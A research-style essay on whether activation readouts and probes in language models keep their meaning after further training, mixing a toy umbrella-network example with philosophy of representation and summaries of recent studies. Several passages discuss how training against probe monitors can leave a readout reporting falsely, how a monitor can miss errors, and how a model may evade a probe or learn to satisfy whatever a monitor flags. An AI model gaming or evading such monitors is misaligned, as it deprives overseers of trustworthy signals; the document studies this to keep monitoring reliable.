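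In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a readout that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and whose direction affects the model's answers. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of many directions, called features, with only a few active at a time. They ranked the 16,384 features by how closely each lined up with the readout, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, so the features most aligned with the readout were mostly not the ones the model's choice responded to most.

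| Features removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| 16 to 54 features high on both lists | 13% to 27% |
| The same number, high on the readout's list only | 6% |
| The same number, at random | 1% |

Removing the features that only the readout weighted heavily shifted the readout's own score about five times as much as removing the shared ones, but it changed fewer answers. The gap in changed answers was narrower when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half: removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing the readout-only features changed 8.5%. So the model uses only part of the readout's direction, and an analyst can't tell which part from the readout's weights.

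Setting 16 shared features to zero also changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign that the features carry evidence for "True". Harding's criteria give a reason for caution, because losing information should make the model less certain, not push it towards one answer. In the umbrella network, setting r to 0 changes all 500 predictions of "umbrella" to other words and none the other way. A value of 0 signals "no rain" to the head, and only a value near 0.5 leaves its prediction uncertain. Setting the features to zero may likewise have replaced the information instead of removing it.

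*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision models that count the objects in an image. It finds that the middle-layer positions that correspond to objects affect the answer, even though a linear readout can barely recover the count from them. It also finds that in the final layer, readouts recover the count accurately from the same positions, but altering them has almost no effect, probably because the network has already passed the count to the position that gives the answer.

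Readouts and interventions sometimes agree. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examines a direction in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. At layer 5, a readout of the direction was 100% accurate, and intervening along it had its largest effect. But the readout was informative throughout layers 0 to 15, so it couldn't have identified layer 5 on its own. In a second model, BAGEL, intervening along the corresponding direction had no effect.

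### Effects for the wrong reason

A network may use a state even if intervening on that state changes nothing. Yetman compares this with a house that a grease fire and a lightning strike set alight at once. Preventing only one would not have saved the house. If the umbrella network had two copies of r and the head used whichever was larger, setting one copy to 0 would change no predictions, and a researcher would have to set both to 0 to see the effect.

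An intervention can also have the predicted effect when the network doesn't normally use the direction. Suppose the head gave r no weight, but an extra unit switched on when r was above 2 and made "umbrella" more likely. No text takes r above 1, so the network never uses r. A researcher who set r to 3 would see the network predict "umbrella" and wrongly conclude that it used r to keep track of rain. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activations outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. This can be harmless, or it can activate hidden circuits whose effects seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. Copying a value along one direction from another run doesn't remove the risk, because that value may never occur together with the rest of the activations.

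*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests how well researchers can detect interventions that work through a pathway ordinary inputs don't use, using models with an artificial pathway of this kind. One check measured how far the altered activations lay from normal ones. On a task about gender, it did worse than guessing, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it never exceeded 0.62 on any task. Checking whether units later in the network were behaving outside their usual range scored 0.82 to 1.00, provided that the pathway showed up in individual units.

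In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on this kind of unusual activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, when one method for finding causal directions was tested on a grammar task, about 30% of its successes relied on it. This doesn't prove that those interventions worked through the wrong mechanism, but a researcher who counted every expected answer as evidence that the model uses the direction would have included them all.

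## If a new loss pushes on a direction, does it still mean the same thing?

The experiments in the last section test a network whose weights are fixed. But developers often train a network further, and the new loss may act on the same direction that a readout uses.

Suppose the developers of the umbrella network want higher scores from the rain readout. They add a second loss that makes no reference to the weather. On each text, it equals the amount by which r falls short of 1, or zero if r is at least 1. Before the new training, r is 0 on the 500 texts that don't mention dark clouds, so the average shortfall is 0.5.

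So far, r has been a weighted sum of the two cues, so no choice of weights can raise it on a text that contains neither. We now add a trainable constant to r, allow r to respond to either cue, and add a unit to the middle layer. Training could then have many outcomes, four of which distinguish between the accounts of meaning.

1. Shift: r = A + 1, so r is 2 when the text mentions dark clouds and 1 when it doesn't. The head now computes 4.39 × r − 6.59 instead of 4.39 × r − 2.20, which moves its threshold from 0.5 to 1.5.
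2. Broadening: r = 1 if the text mentions dark clouds or people hurrying, and the head still uses r as before.
3. Relocation: r = 1 on every text, and the head ignores it. The head uses a new unit, s, which equals A.
4. Capture: r = 1 on every text, and the head still uses it as before.

The new loss can't change the head directly. The head comes after r and doesn't affect its value, so the gradient of the new loss is zero for every weight in the head. The head does change in the shift and the relocation, so training in those cases must also have included the original next-word prediction loss.

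The next table shows what a researcher would measure on the 1,000 texts. The old readout still outputs "rain" when r is at least 0.5. The new readout is the best one a researcher could fit to the whole middle layer after training.

| | Bits r carries about rain | Old readout right | New readout right | Network right | Predictions that change if we set r to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.53 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 500 |
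| Shift | 0.53 | 500 | 900 | 900 | 500 |
| Broadening | 0.25 | 750 | 750 | 750 | 710 |
| Relocation | 0 | 500 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Capture | 0 | 500 | 600 | 500 | 1,000 |

To ask what happens to r's meaning, we assume that before the new training r = 1 meant that it was raining and r = 0 meant that it wasn't. Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt this, but those doubts apply equally to all four outcomes.

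### Shift

Mutual information depends on how r groups the texts, not on which number it gives each group, so it stays at 0.53 bits. On the correlation account, the direction therefore still represents the weather. But r = 1 has changed from good evidence of rain to good evidence of a dry day. Before training, 450 of the 500 texts with r = 1 were about rainy days. Now the 500 texts with r = 1 are the ones without dark clouds, and only 50 of them are about rainy days.

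Dretske's later work can accommodate both facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote in 1995 that a system represents a property if it has the function of indicating that property, and that it does so by entering different states for different values of the property. For example, part of the visual system might represent a line's orientation by having one state for each orientation. On this view, the direction has the function of indicating the weather, and its values are the code it uses to do so. The code can change while the direction still represents the weather.

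The causal-role account leads to the same conclusion. The text's effect on r and r's effect on the head have changed together, so r = 2 now does what r = 1 used to do. We could show this with what Baker and colleagues call neural stitching, which means feeding one network's activations into the later layers of another and checking how well the combination works. If we feed the old network's r into the new head, the head never predicts "umbrella", because neither 0 nor 1 reaches the new threshold. If we add 1 to r first, the combination is right on 900 texts again.

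The training-history account gives different answers depending on whether original or recent selection counts. The original training fitted the head to respond to r = 1 with "umbrella", because "umbrella" followed on most of those texts. If each value keeps the function it got then, r = 1 still means rain and is now false on 450 texts out of 500, while r = 2 never had a function and means nothing. This is a strange conclusion about a network that predicts as well as it ever did. If recent selection counts, r = 1 means that it isn't raining, because the prediction loss moved the head's threshold to suit the new values, and r = 1 is false on only 50 texts. A defender of original selection could also reach a sensible answer by following Dretske and assigning the function to the whole direction, because training kept the direction for varying with the weather, and it still does.

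On the purpose account, the answer depends on whose purpose counts. For people who use the network's predictions, r contributes the same thing as before. But people who watch the readout take any value above 0.5 as a report of rain, so they now get that report on all 1,000 texts, and it is false on 500. Baker and colleagues call it "misuse" when a state contains relevant information in a good format but whatever receives it responds wrongly. The old readout misuses r in this sense, and moving its threshold to 1.5 would fix the problem. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes this kind of drift, which researchers can undo by fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, from a collapse in which the activations no longer contain the content.

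### Broadening

After broadening, r = 1 on 710 texts, of which 480 are about rainy days. The information that r carries about rain falls to

I(rain; r) = H(0.71) − ½ H(0.96) − ½ H(0.46) ≈ 0.87 − 0.12 − 0.50 = 0.25 bits

because r is 1 on 96% of rainy days and 46% of dry ones. It carries 0.38 bits about whether the text mentions dark clouds and the same about hurrying people. About "the text mentions dark clouds or people hurrying" it carries 0.87 bits, which is all the information a variable with these frequencies can carry.

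If a direction r means whatever it carries the most information about, then any text the new loss makes r respond to becomes part of r's meaning, and r is never wrong. This is the disjunction problem, here caused by training.

The causal-role account now also gives two answers, depending on whether output role or input role fixes the content. The output role of r hasn't changed, since r = 1 still makes the head predict "umbrella". If output role fixes the content, r = 1 still means rain. It is then false on 230 dry days, and r = 0 is false on 20 rainy ones, for a total of 250 errors, up from 100. If input role fixes the content, r = 1 means that the text contains at least one of the two cues, and it is always true.

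If original selection fixes what r means, then r still means rain on this view too, and it is false on 250 texts. If recent selection fixes it, the answer depends on what the new training selected r for. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) suggests that fine-tuning on outputs labeled "true" can give a model functions that involve the world, if its internal states map onto some external state of affairs.

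The new loss fails this condition. It pushes r upwards on every text where r is below 1, and it would push just as hard if all the dry days had been rainy. It therefore can't have selected r for tracking rain, hurrying people, or anything else. Any recent selection for tracking must come from the prediction loss, so r still means rain if training still uses that loss. Otherwise, r has no recently selected content. If the developers had rewarded r only on texts labelled as rainy, the pushes would have depended on the weather, at least as far as the labels were accurate.

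On the purpose account, r still contributes to predictions of rain, though less well, and its content is unchanged. The network and the old readout make the same 250 errors, so both groups of users are worse off by the same amount.

### Relocation and capture

In both a relocation and a capture, r is 1 on every text, so it carries no information. On the correlation account, r therefore represents nothing in either network and can't be used to tell them apart, even though one predicts the next word as well as before and the other predicts "umbrella" every time.

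Setting r to 0 distinguishes the two cases, since it changes no predictions after a relocation and all 1,000 after a capture. On the causal-role account, r means nothing after a relocation, because the text doesn't affect it and it doesn't affect the output. The new unit s has taken over both roles, so it now carries the content. After a capture, r keeps its output role. If that role fixes the content, r = 1 still means rain and is false on all 500 dry days. If the input role fixes it, r = 1 means at most that there is a text, which is always true.

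On the training-history account, whether a stuck r is false or represents nothing depends on which history counts. In a variant of the Swampman story, Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard assembling a replica of his car with a fuel gauge that doesn't move. He argued that this gauge isn't broken because nobody designed it, whereas a stuck gauge in his real car would be. If original selection counts, r is like the gauge in the real car, so it still means rain after a relocation or a capture, and it is false on 500 texts.

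If recent selection counts instead, r isn't malfunctioning, just as a penguin's flipper isn't a failed wing. If the new loss has replaced the old one, training now selects r only for being high, and r does this perfectly. The formula Goldstein and Levinstein offer would give the same result, because it bases the function of a configuration of weights on its role in minimising the training loss.

But this doesn't show that r has a new content, because something can have a function without representing anything, as a heart does. Landau and Keren allow that learning can give internal states content, but only if those states reliably help guide successful behaviour. A number that never varies can't guide anything, so on this account r no longer means anything after a capture, even though it has gained a function.

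People who use the network's predictions don't benefit from a relocated r, so it has no content for them. A captured r is harder to classify, because it affects every prediction but doesn't help with any in particular. As with the rewired network, a defender of deployment functions can call a captured r a failed detector of rain only by appealing to the network's past.

The readout is a simpler case because somebody built it on r to detect rain. In both outcomes, it falsely reports rain on 500 dry days.

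### The verdicts side by side

In the next table, "kept" means that r still represents whether it is raining. The counts cover both values of r. Before the new training, r was wrong on 100 texts.

| | Shift | Broadening | Relocation | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | kept, with a new code | changed, never false | no content | no content |
| Role, by what affects r | kept, with a new code | changed, never false | no content | none, or always true |
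| Role, by what r affects | kept, with a new code | kept, false on 250 | no content | kept, false on 500 |
| Original selection | kept, with a new code; or, value by value, r = 1 is false on 450 | kept, false on 250 | kept, false on 500 | kept, false on 500 |
| Recent selection | kept, with a new code | kept and false on 250, if the prediction loss is in force | no content | no content |
| Purpose, for users of the predictions | kept, with a new code | kept, false on 250 | no content | none, or kept and false on 500 |
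| Purpose, for users of the old readout | false on 500 | false on 250 | false on 500 | false on 500 |

Assuming a different initial content would change some counts but not the pattern. For instance, if r = 1 meant from the start that the text mentions dark clouds, then under original selection it is false on 210 texts after broadening, instead of 250.

### Has it changed its meaning, or is it false?

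Robert Cummins distinguishes between a representation's target and its content. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone mistakes crumpled paper blowing down the street for a cat. The paper is the target, "cat" is the content, and the error is the mismatch between them. The target of r is the weather on the day that the text describes. Further training changes which texts make r equal to 1. If r's content stays the same, mismatches become more frequent. If the content changes to fit the new texts, there are no more mismatches than before, and possibly fewer.

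After broadening, the measurements do little to settle whether r = 1 still means the same thing. One developer says it still means rain and that a quarter of r's values are now false. Another says it now means "dark clouds or hurrying people" and is always true. They agree on the weights, every activation, the 0.25 bits, and the result of every intervention.

The developers could also check whether the rest of the network has adjusted to the new r. Straight after broadening, the head still gives "umbrella" a probability of 0.9 when r = 1, although "umbrella" follows only 480 of those 710 texts, or 68%. The head is treating r as the strong sign of rain it used to be, which fits the view that r has kept its meaning and become false. If the developers continue to train on next words, the head's probabilities will move towards 0.68 when r = 1 and 0.07 when r = 0. The head will then treat r =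 1 as the weaker sign it has become, which strengthens the case for a change of meaning.

This adjustment is complete in a shift and hasn't started in a capture. So if output role or recent selection fixes content, then when r changes, its meaning changes if its consumers change with it, and it becomes false if they don't. Researchers can test for this, but the test works only on those two accounts. On the view that original selection fixes content, a head can adjust perfectly to a state that is systematically false, as a sailor can learn to correct for a compass that always points ten degrees off.

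The accounts disagree most clearly about capture. Everyone can accept that r = 1 on all 1,000 texts, that it carries 0 bits about rain, that the old readout is right half the time, and that setting r to 0 changes every prediction. But on the correlation and recent-selection accounts, r doesn't represent the weather and so can't be wrong about it, while on the original-selection and output-role accounts, r represents rain on all 1,000 texts and is wrong on 500. Further experiments on the network wouldn't settle this, because both sides expect the same results.

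A shift produces a similar clash between identical networks, as the accidental umbrella network did. Suppose someone trains a new network from scratch, only to predict next words, and by luck it ends up with r = A + 1 and the matching head. If each value keeps its original function, r = 1 is false on 450 texts in the shifted network and on 50 in the new one.

### Which verdicts matter to someone who relies on the readout?

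People who rely on a readout want to know several different things, and different rows of the table of verdicts answer them.

Someone who wants to know whether it rained needs the bottom row. The old readout is wrong on 500 texts after a shift, a relocation or a capture, and on 250 after broadening. Neither these counts nor the practical effects of the errors depend on whether r has changed its meaning, kept it and become false, or lost it.

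How to repair the readout depends on what happened to the information. After a shift, moving the threshold is enough. After a relocation, a new threshold on r can't help, but a new readout fitted to the whole layer will use s and be right on 900 texts. After broadening, even the best new readout is right on only 750. After a capture, it is right on only 600, because only the unit for hurrying people remains. In those last two cases, the developers have to retrain the network or go back to an earlier copy.

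Sometimes the readout's user wants to know whether the network is acting as if it were raining, rather than whether it is raining. For this, the output role of r matters. After a capture, the old readout is right on all 1,000 texts, because the network acts as if it were raining on every one. After a shift or a relocation, the same readout is wrong about the network on 500 texts. A developer who trains a readout for false claims to stay low would face the same four outcomes with the sign reversed. The readout would stay low after either a relocation or a capture, but after a relocation the network would still distinguish true claims from false ones somewhere else, whereas after a capture it would treat every claim as true.

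In these cases, comparing the old readout with the network's predictions is a misleading way to check whether the new loss has damaged them. After a shift or a relocation, the two disagree on 500 texts, but the network's predictions are correct. After broadening or a capture, the two agree on every text, but the network is wrong on 250 texts in the first case and 500 in the second. A developer who investigated only when the two disagreed would therefore find no errors in the network's predictions and miss the cases in which the new loss had caused them.

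The original-selection row matters least for these decisions. It records what r was for, which a developer needs to know to call a constant r a failure. But the people who built the readout have their own record of the readout's purpose.

### Does keeping the original loss keep the meaning?

The developers might hope to protect r by continuing to train the network on next-word prediction while rewarding high readings. The next table compares the two losses for each outcome. The prediction loss is the network's average surprise at the next word.

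| | Prediction loss (bits) | Average shortfall of r |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Shift | 0.47 | 0 |
| Broadening | 0.94, or 0.75 once the head has adjusted | 0.29 |
| Relocation | 0.47 | 0 |
| Capture | 1.74 | 0 |

When the network is trained on both losses, broadening lowers the total loss from its starting point only if the developers set the penalty for each unit of shortfall above about 1.3 bits, and a capture does so only above about 2.5 bits. A shift or a relocation lowers the total at any penalty, because each removes the whole shortfall without changing the predictions. The prediction loss is therefore good at discouraging the outcomes that damage the network. But it can't favour a shift over a relocation, because the two have exactly the same losses, even though r carries 0.53 bits about rain in one and none in the other.

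The same is true of penalties that tie a network to its earlier outputs. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), for example, trains models on the scores of readouts and adds a penalty that grows as their predictions on ordinary requests move away from the original model's. Such a penalty constrains the network's outputs, but many arrangements of the middle layers give the same output.

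The original loss preserves different things on different accounts of meaning. On the correlation account, it preserves content in the layer but not in r. By the inequality Harding uses, a prediction loss of 0.47 bits guarantees that the middle layer carries at least 0.53 bits about the next word, whichever units carry them. On the causal-role account, it guarantees that something plays the old role, which after a relocation is s. If original selection fixes content, the original loss isn't needed to preserve it, because later training can't remove the old function. But r can then keep its meaning while being wrong about half the time.

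Recent selection is the hardest to judge, because both losses may maintain the same connection. *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (Schwartz 1999) describes a parallel in birds. Birds whose feathers are worse for flying might die of cold before they ever try to fly. Selection would then keep the better feathers, but not because they help with flight, even though the birds fly with them. Suppose that r = A and the connection from dark clouds to r falls from 1 to 0.9. The prediction loss pushes it back up because the network's predictions have become less accurate, and the new loss pushes it back up because r is below 1. If the new loss rises by one bit per unit of shortfall, it pushes more than three times as hard as the prediction loss, and it would do so even if clouds had nothing to do with rain.

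Schwartz thinks that biologists can almost never be sure which effect recent selection has maintained, but developers can compute the gradient of each loss separately and see which one is holding a connection in place. In Schwartz's own theory, a trait that selection once favoured for some effect only has to have been useful recently through that effect to keep its function. By this standard, r keeps its function after a shift or broadening and loses it after a relocation or a capture, whichever loss pushed on it most.

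A developer who wants to preserve content in r itself could keep the prediction loss and also freeze the head. The head gives weight only to r, so the content can no longer move elsewhere, and a shift would spoil the predictions. The two losses then push r in opposite directions on the 500 texts without dark clouds. If r takes a single value on those texts and each unit of shortfall adds one bit to the loss, the total loss is lowest when that value is about 0.26. The head gives "umbrella" a probability of 0.26 there instead of 0.1, and the old readout is still right on 900 texts. On the causal-role account, r has kept exactly the same output role and nearly the same input role. But if each unit adds more than about 2.5 bits, the best value exceeds 0.5, and both the head and the readout classify every day as rainy.

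None of this directly protects the readout's users, because the network doesn't use the readout to make predictions, so no gradient adjusts it when r changes. After each round of training, users can find out whether the readout is still accurate only by testing it again on texts about days whose weather they know.

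## What happened to readouts in models that were trained further?

Several research groups have taken a readout made before further training and tried it on the model afterwards, and in most cases it still worked. But the training in these experiments was mostly ordinary fine-tuning, or used rewards that didn't depend on the activations the readout scored afterwards. The experiments are therefore better evidence about ordinary training than about training on a loss that depends on the readout. Some of them measure only whether the activations still carry the information, while others measure what the model does with it, so they bear on different accounts of meaning.

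### Training on a frozen copy's activations

As the first section described, Prasad and colleagues used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct its false claims over 360 steps. At each step, the student wrote 32 responses to each claim that a monitoring probe had flagged, and reward probes on the frozen copy scored them. A response could earn that score only if the original Gemma also judged it readable and specific.

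Each of these probes was a small attention network, not a single direction. It took activations from layer 20, or from layers 20 and 30, and combined them across tokens, giving different tokens different weights. The results therefore concern readouts in general and don't show what happened to any particular direction in the activation space.

The counts in the appendix are enough to recompute the reported 58% reduction in hallucinations. A test answer contained about 63 checkable claims. The averages over three random seeds are as follows.

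| | False claims per answer | Share of the original 17.5 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, with its retractions and corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35% |
| The same, after allowing for the claims that these responses put right or spoiled | 7.4 | 13% |

The 35 points come from the model making fewer false claims in the rest of an answer once it contains a few corrections, perhaps because the corrections make it more cautious. The 13 points come from the corrections themselves. The monitor caught about 5.4 false claims per answer, and the model fixed or retracted 3.1 of them. But the monitor also flagged 0.9 true claims per answer, and the model changed all of them.

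The reward explains this last result. Standing by a flagged claim always earned 0, while a readable and specific retraction or correction always earned more than 0, whatever the probe's score. With one attempt per claim, the original model left 29% to 44% of the wrongly flagged claims alone, and after training it left almost none. On the training-history account, then, the reward selected for retracting or correcting whatever the monitor flagged, not for checking whether the monitor was right.

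Only the first 10 points are independent of how well the probes work on the trained model, because the other 48 rely on a monitor that runs on that model's activations. Some of that benefit needs no training, since the original Gemma already reached a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitor and inserted corrections.

### Do the same probes work on the trained model?

The monitor flags a claim when its score is at least 0.7, and Prasad and colleagues kept that threshold after training. According to the counts in their appendix, it caught 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's, while false alarms rose only from 1.2 to 1.3 per answer. This is good evidence that the monitor still worked after training. Because the threshold was fixed, it is evidence about the scores themselves as well as how they rank claims.

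The reward probes are a more interesting case because the training had rewarded high scores from them. Prasad and colleagues had the trained model write 32 responses to each flagged claim. A majority vote decided between retracting and correcting, and a reward probe then picked the best response of the winning kind. They did this once with the probes on the frozen original's activations and once with the probes on the trained model's. The chosen responses fixed or retracted essentially the same share of claims in both cases, so they concluded that the probes rank the responses the same way on both models.

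They report this comparison for one random seed. The appendix also lists two versions of the best-of-32 test for each of three seeds. Their success rates are within one percentage point of each other, but the appendix doesn't explain the label that distinguishes the two versions.

The test also depends only on the order of the scores. If three responses scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on the frozen copy and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on the trained model, the probe would pick the same one both times. In the shift outcome from the last section, the umbrella network's r rises by 1 on every text. This makes the old readout wrong on half of the texts, but a ranking test would miss it because their order stays the same.

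Another reason for caution is that good ranking made little difference by the end of training. Choosing among 32 responses raised the share of caught claims that the original model fixed or retracted from 17% to 31%, but it raised the trained model's share only from 52% to 55%. The trained model's outright fixes rose more, from 17% to 23%, but the vote between retracting and correcting may account for part of that. So even if a reward probe had lost its ability to rank the trained model's responses, the success rate might have fallen by only a few points.

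The rewards came from the frozen copy, so no gradient passed through the student's own readout. Training a model against a readout of its own activations has sometimes made the readout unreliable. Prasad and colleagues think that, in their setup, the student found it easier to learn to correct mistakes than to evade the probe, but they say more training might reverse this.

On the correlation account, these results are evidence that the content stayed, because the old probes can still extract the information from the activations. On the purpose account, the probes still do the job people built them for. The results provide no evidence about causal role, because the transfer test didn't change the student's activations to see whether the student uses what the probes measure when deciding to retract a claim.

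### A direction can turn without spoiling its readout

Ordinary fine-tuning can move a model's activations much further. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested linear probes for harmful requests on four base models, which are trained only to predict text. Each had two successors, a chat model from the same developer and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which here meant fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with a stronger model.

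The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process and its counterpart asks how to kill a person. Tsatsos fitted each probe on the base model and applied it unchanged to the successors. The measure was AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC ranged from 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models. It changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 on the distilled models and between −0.006 and +0.027 on the chat models.

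Yet the line from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had turned by 17° to 35°. To see why the probes still worked, suppose that in the base model the two averages lie 1 unit apart along (1, 0). After a turn of 30°, the same gap runs along (0.87, 0.5). The old probe measures only the first coordinate, so the gap it measures is 0.87 instead of 1. If the prompts are as spread out as before, the probe loses 13% of its separation, which lowers an AUC near 0.9 only slightly. The probes on the distilled models kept between 88% and 98% of the separation available to a freshly fitted probe, more than the angle predicts for all four models. Tsatsos suggests that part of the turn was in directions that the probe doesn't measure, but calls the pattern exploratory.

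During distillation, the safety direction turned by a similar amount to 38 control directions that Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether the prompt began with "How". The angle didn't predict how much accuracy a probe gained or lost, so developers can't use the angle between an old and a new direction as a substitute for testing the old readout.

On the correlation account, it is unclear which line is the representation, because the old line still carries the information and so does the successor's own line, about 30° away. Setting the activations along each line and comparing the effects on the model's answers could decide between them on the causal-role account, but Tsatsos ran no causal test.

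A second set of prompts, from the benchmark OR-Bench, includes requests that sound harmful but are benign. At its default threshold, the probe flagged 29% to 42% of these requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. The AUC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042 after distillation, so the scores of harmful prompts presumably rose as well. This looks like a mild version of the shift outcome, in which the probe's ranking of prompts holds but its threshold no longer fits the scores. Someone using the probe as a filter would see more false alarms, even though the AUC barely changed.

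Tsatsos also compared the probes with a classifier that used only the text of the prompt. On XSTest, the probes' AUC was higher by about 0.15 or more for every model. On OR-Bench, their lead was 0.11 or less for three of the four models, so the probes respond partly to how harmful a request sounds. The experiment can't establish whether "harmful" was the right label in the base model, because a direction that meant "sounds harmful" there and kept that meaning would have transferred just as well.

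### The information stays and the model uses it differently

To find a change of role, researchers have to compare the information in a model's activations with the model's answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) made this comparison for six base models and their post-trained versions (post-training is the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant). The models had to judge whether German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries were written by a human or an AI.

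Laubrock measures success with d′, which is 0 at chance, about 1 when the AUC is 0.76, and negative when the judge usually ranks the texts in the wrong order. Linear probes separated the two kinds of text in every model, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper articles and 3.70 for the summaries. The models' own answers were often near chance, and post-training lowered their d′ by 0.34 on average. For example, Gemma 3 12B fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on the summaries. The average decline appeared with all three wordings of the question, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version showed a decline with every wording.

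These scores come from probes fitted separately to each model, so they show that the information remained available but not whether it stayed on the same line. Classifiers that only counted words did at least as well as the probes, so the information was easy to find in the text itself.

Laubrock then located the change with activation patching, a relative of the interchange interventions described earlier. This method runs one version of a model on a prompt and replaces its internal states at chosen positions with those from another version's run on the same prompt. The experiment used OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of post-training. From the middle layers onwards, swapping the states at positions after the text, where the model processes the question, transferred the change in the answers, but swapping the states at the text's own positions didn't.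 In the earlier layers, the states of the text contributed in one of the two models.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing causal role before and after training. From the middle layers on, the two versions' states for the text were close to interchangeable, so if content depends only on how the text affects those states, it stayed the same. But later processing used the states differently after training, so if content depends on their whole causal role, they now mean something different. A developer with only a probe would have missed this change.

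Post-training can also improve how a model uses a representation. Laubrock's probes identified true negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly on such statements, and post-training corrected their answers. Laubrock traced this improvement in four models. From the middle layers on, it lay in the states after the statement. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement also contributed, strongly in one model.

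In another experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations and about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of whether German news texts were by a human or an AI. The model's answers improved on the newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on the chats. The probes at the positions of the text changed little. On the chats, the new answers followed a probe that Laubrock had fitted to news in the base model before this training.

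The reason seems to be that no single direction tracks AI authorship across kinds of text. In the Gemma and Qwen models, a probe fitted to the newspaper articles had already ranked the chats in the wrong order, with a d′ of roughly −0.5. The 2,000 labels were correct for every training text whether they selected the model's judgement for tracking AI authorship or for tracking whatever distinguishes AI-written news. If they selected it for tracking AI authorship, the model's answers on chats are systematic errors. If they selected it for tracking the features of AI-written news, the underlying state may be correct about those features, and the error lies in taking them as signs of AI authorship in a chat. This is the disjunction problem, except that here the experimenter knows exactly which texts were used for the selection.

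### Holding a direction fixed

The experiments so far used readouts for concepts chosen in advance. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, instead followed thousands of directions at once through the training of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. The model received a reward when its answer to a maths problem was correct and inside a required wrapper, such as an answer tag. Du and colleagues saved 13 checkpoints (copies of the model) from step 0 to step 600.

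Du and colleagues' method, Fixed-SAE Track, uses a sparse autoencoder like the one described in the section on tests. They trained a single autoencoder on activations pooled from all 13 checkpoints, with 12,288 features of which 32 are active at a time, then froze it and ran it on each checkpoint. Training a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint would have prevented direct comparison, because feature 12 in one has no connection to feature 12 in another. The drift of a feature is the change in its average activation between the first and last checkpoints.

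The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, close to the output. Individual features drifted by up to 0.81 in other comparisons in the paper, so the contrast between layers is more informative than the absolute sizes. About ten features accounted for most of the change. Those active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps grew, while those active on the people, objects and units in the problems shrank.

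Du and colleagues tested whether the growing features affected the output by adding the features' directions to the activations of the original model, without further training, at several strengths.

| | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Wrapper present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original model with the directions added at strength 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
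| Model after reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steered at strength 10, the original model behaved much like the trained one. Random directions didn't have the same effect, and at strength 20 the model almost never gave a correct answer. The differences in the middle column are within the margin of error, so both the steering and the short training seem mainly to have made the model put its answers in the required format. Longer training raised the share of correct answers in any format from 30% to 41%.

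On the causal-role account, this result fits the view that the directions kept their content. They could already produce the formatting before training, so their role in the output was in place, and training mostly raised their values. But the result is for a set of directions added together, and it covers only the original model, not the trained one.

A second set of features behaved differently. When Du and colleagues removed a group they associated with arithmetic from the trained model, its accuracy on the maths benchmark GSM8K fell from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point. But setting the arithmetic features to a high value in the original model raised accuracy by only 6 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by about 34. They also found that these features stay active while the trained model writes but fade in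 the original. The trained model therefore depends on features that have little effect when switched on in the original. Their role may have changed, but the two interventions aren't equivalent. Removing a feature can break a calculation that depends on it, but holding it at a constant value can't supply the right number at the right moment.

### Why a fixed direction can change its meaning

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies a frozen autoencoder to Gemma 3 1B IT during fine-tuning on four tasks. It argues that because the autoencoder can't adapt, any change in its output must reflect a change in the model. That is right, and it makes measurements at different checkpoints comparable. But although feature 4974 in a frozen autoencoder is the same list of numbers at every checkpoint, it doesn't necessarily mean the same thing at each one.

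In the umbrella network, the direction d = (1, 0) is the same before the new loss and after all four outcomes in the last section. After a relocation, however, r no longer responds to the text and the head ignores r. A frozen dictionary that included d would still list it as the same feature. Du and colleagues fixed the vehicle by construction, but the accounts of meaning depend on which texts move the vehicle, what later layers do with it, what training kept it for, or what people use it for. All of these can change while the direction stays the same.

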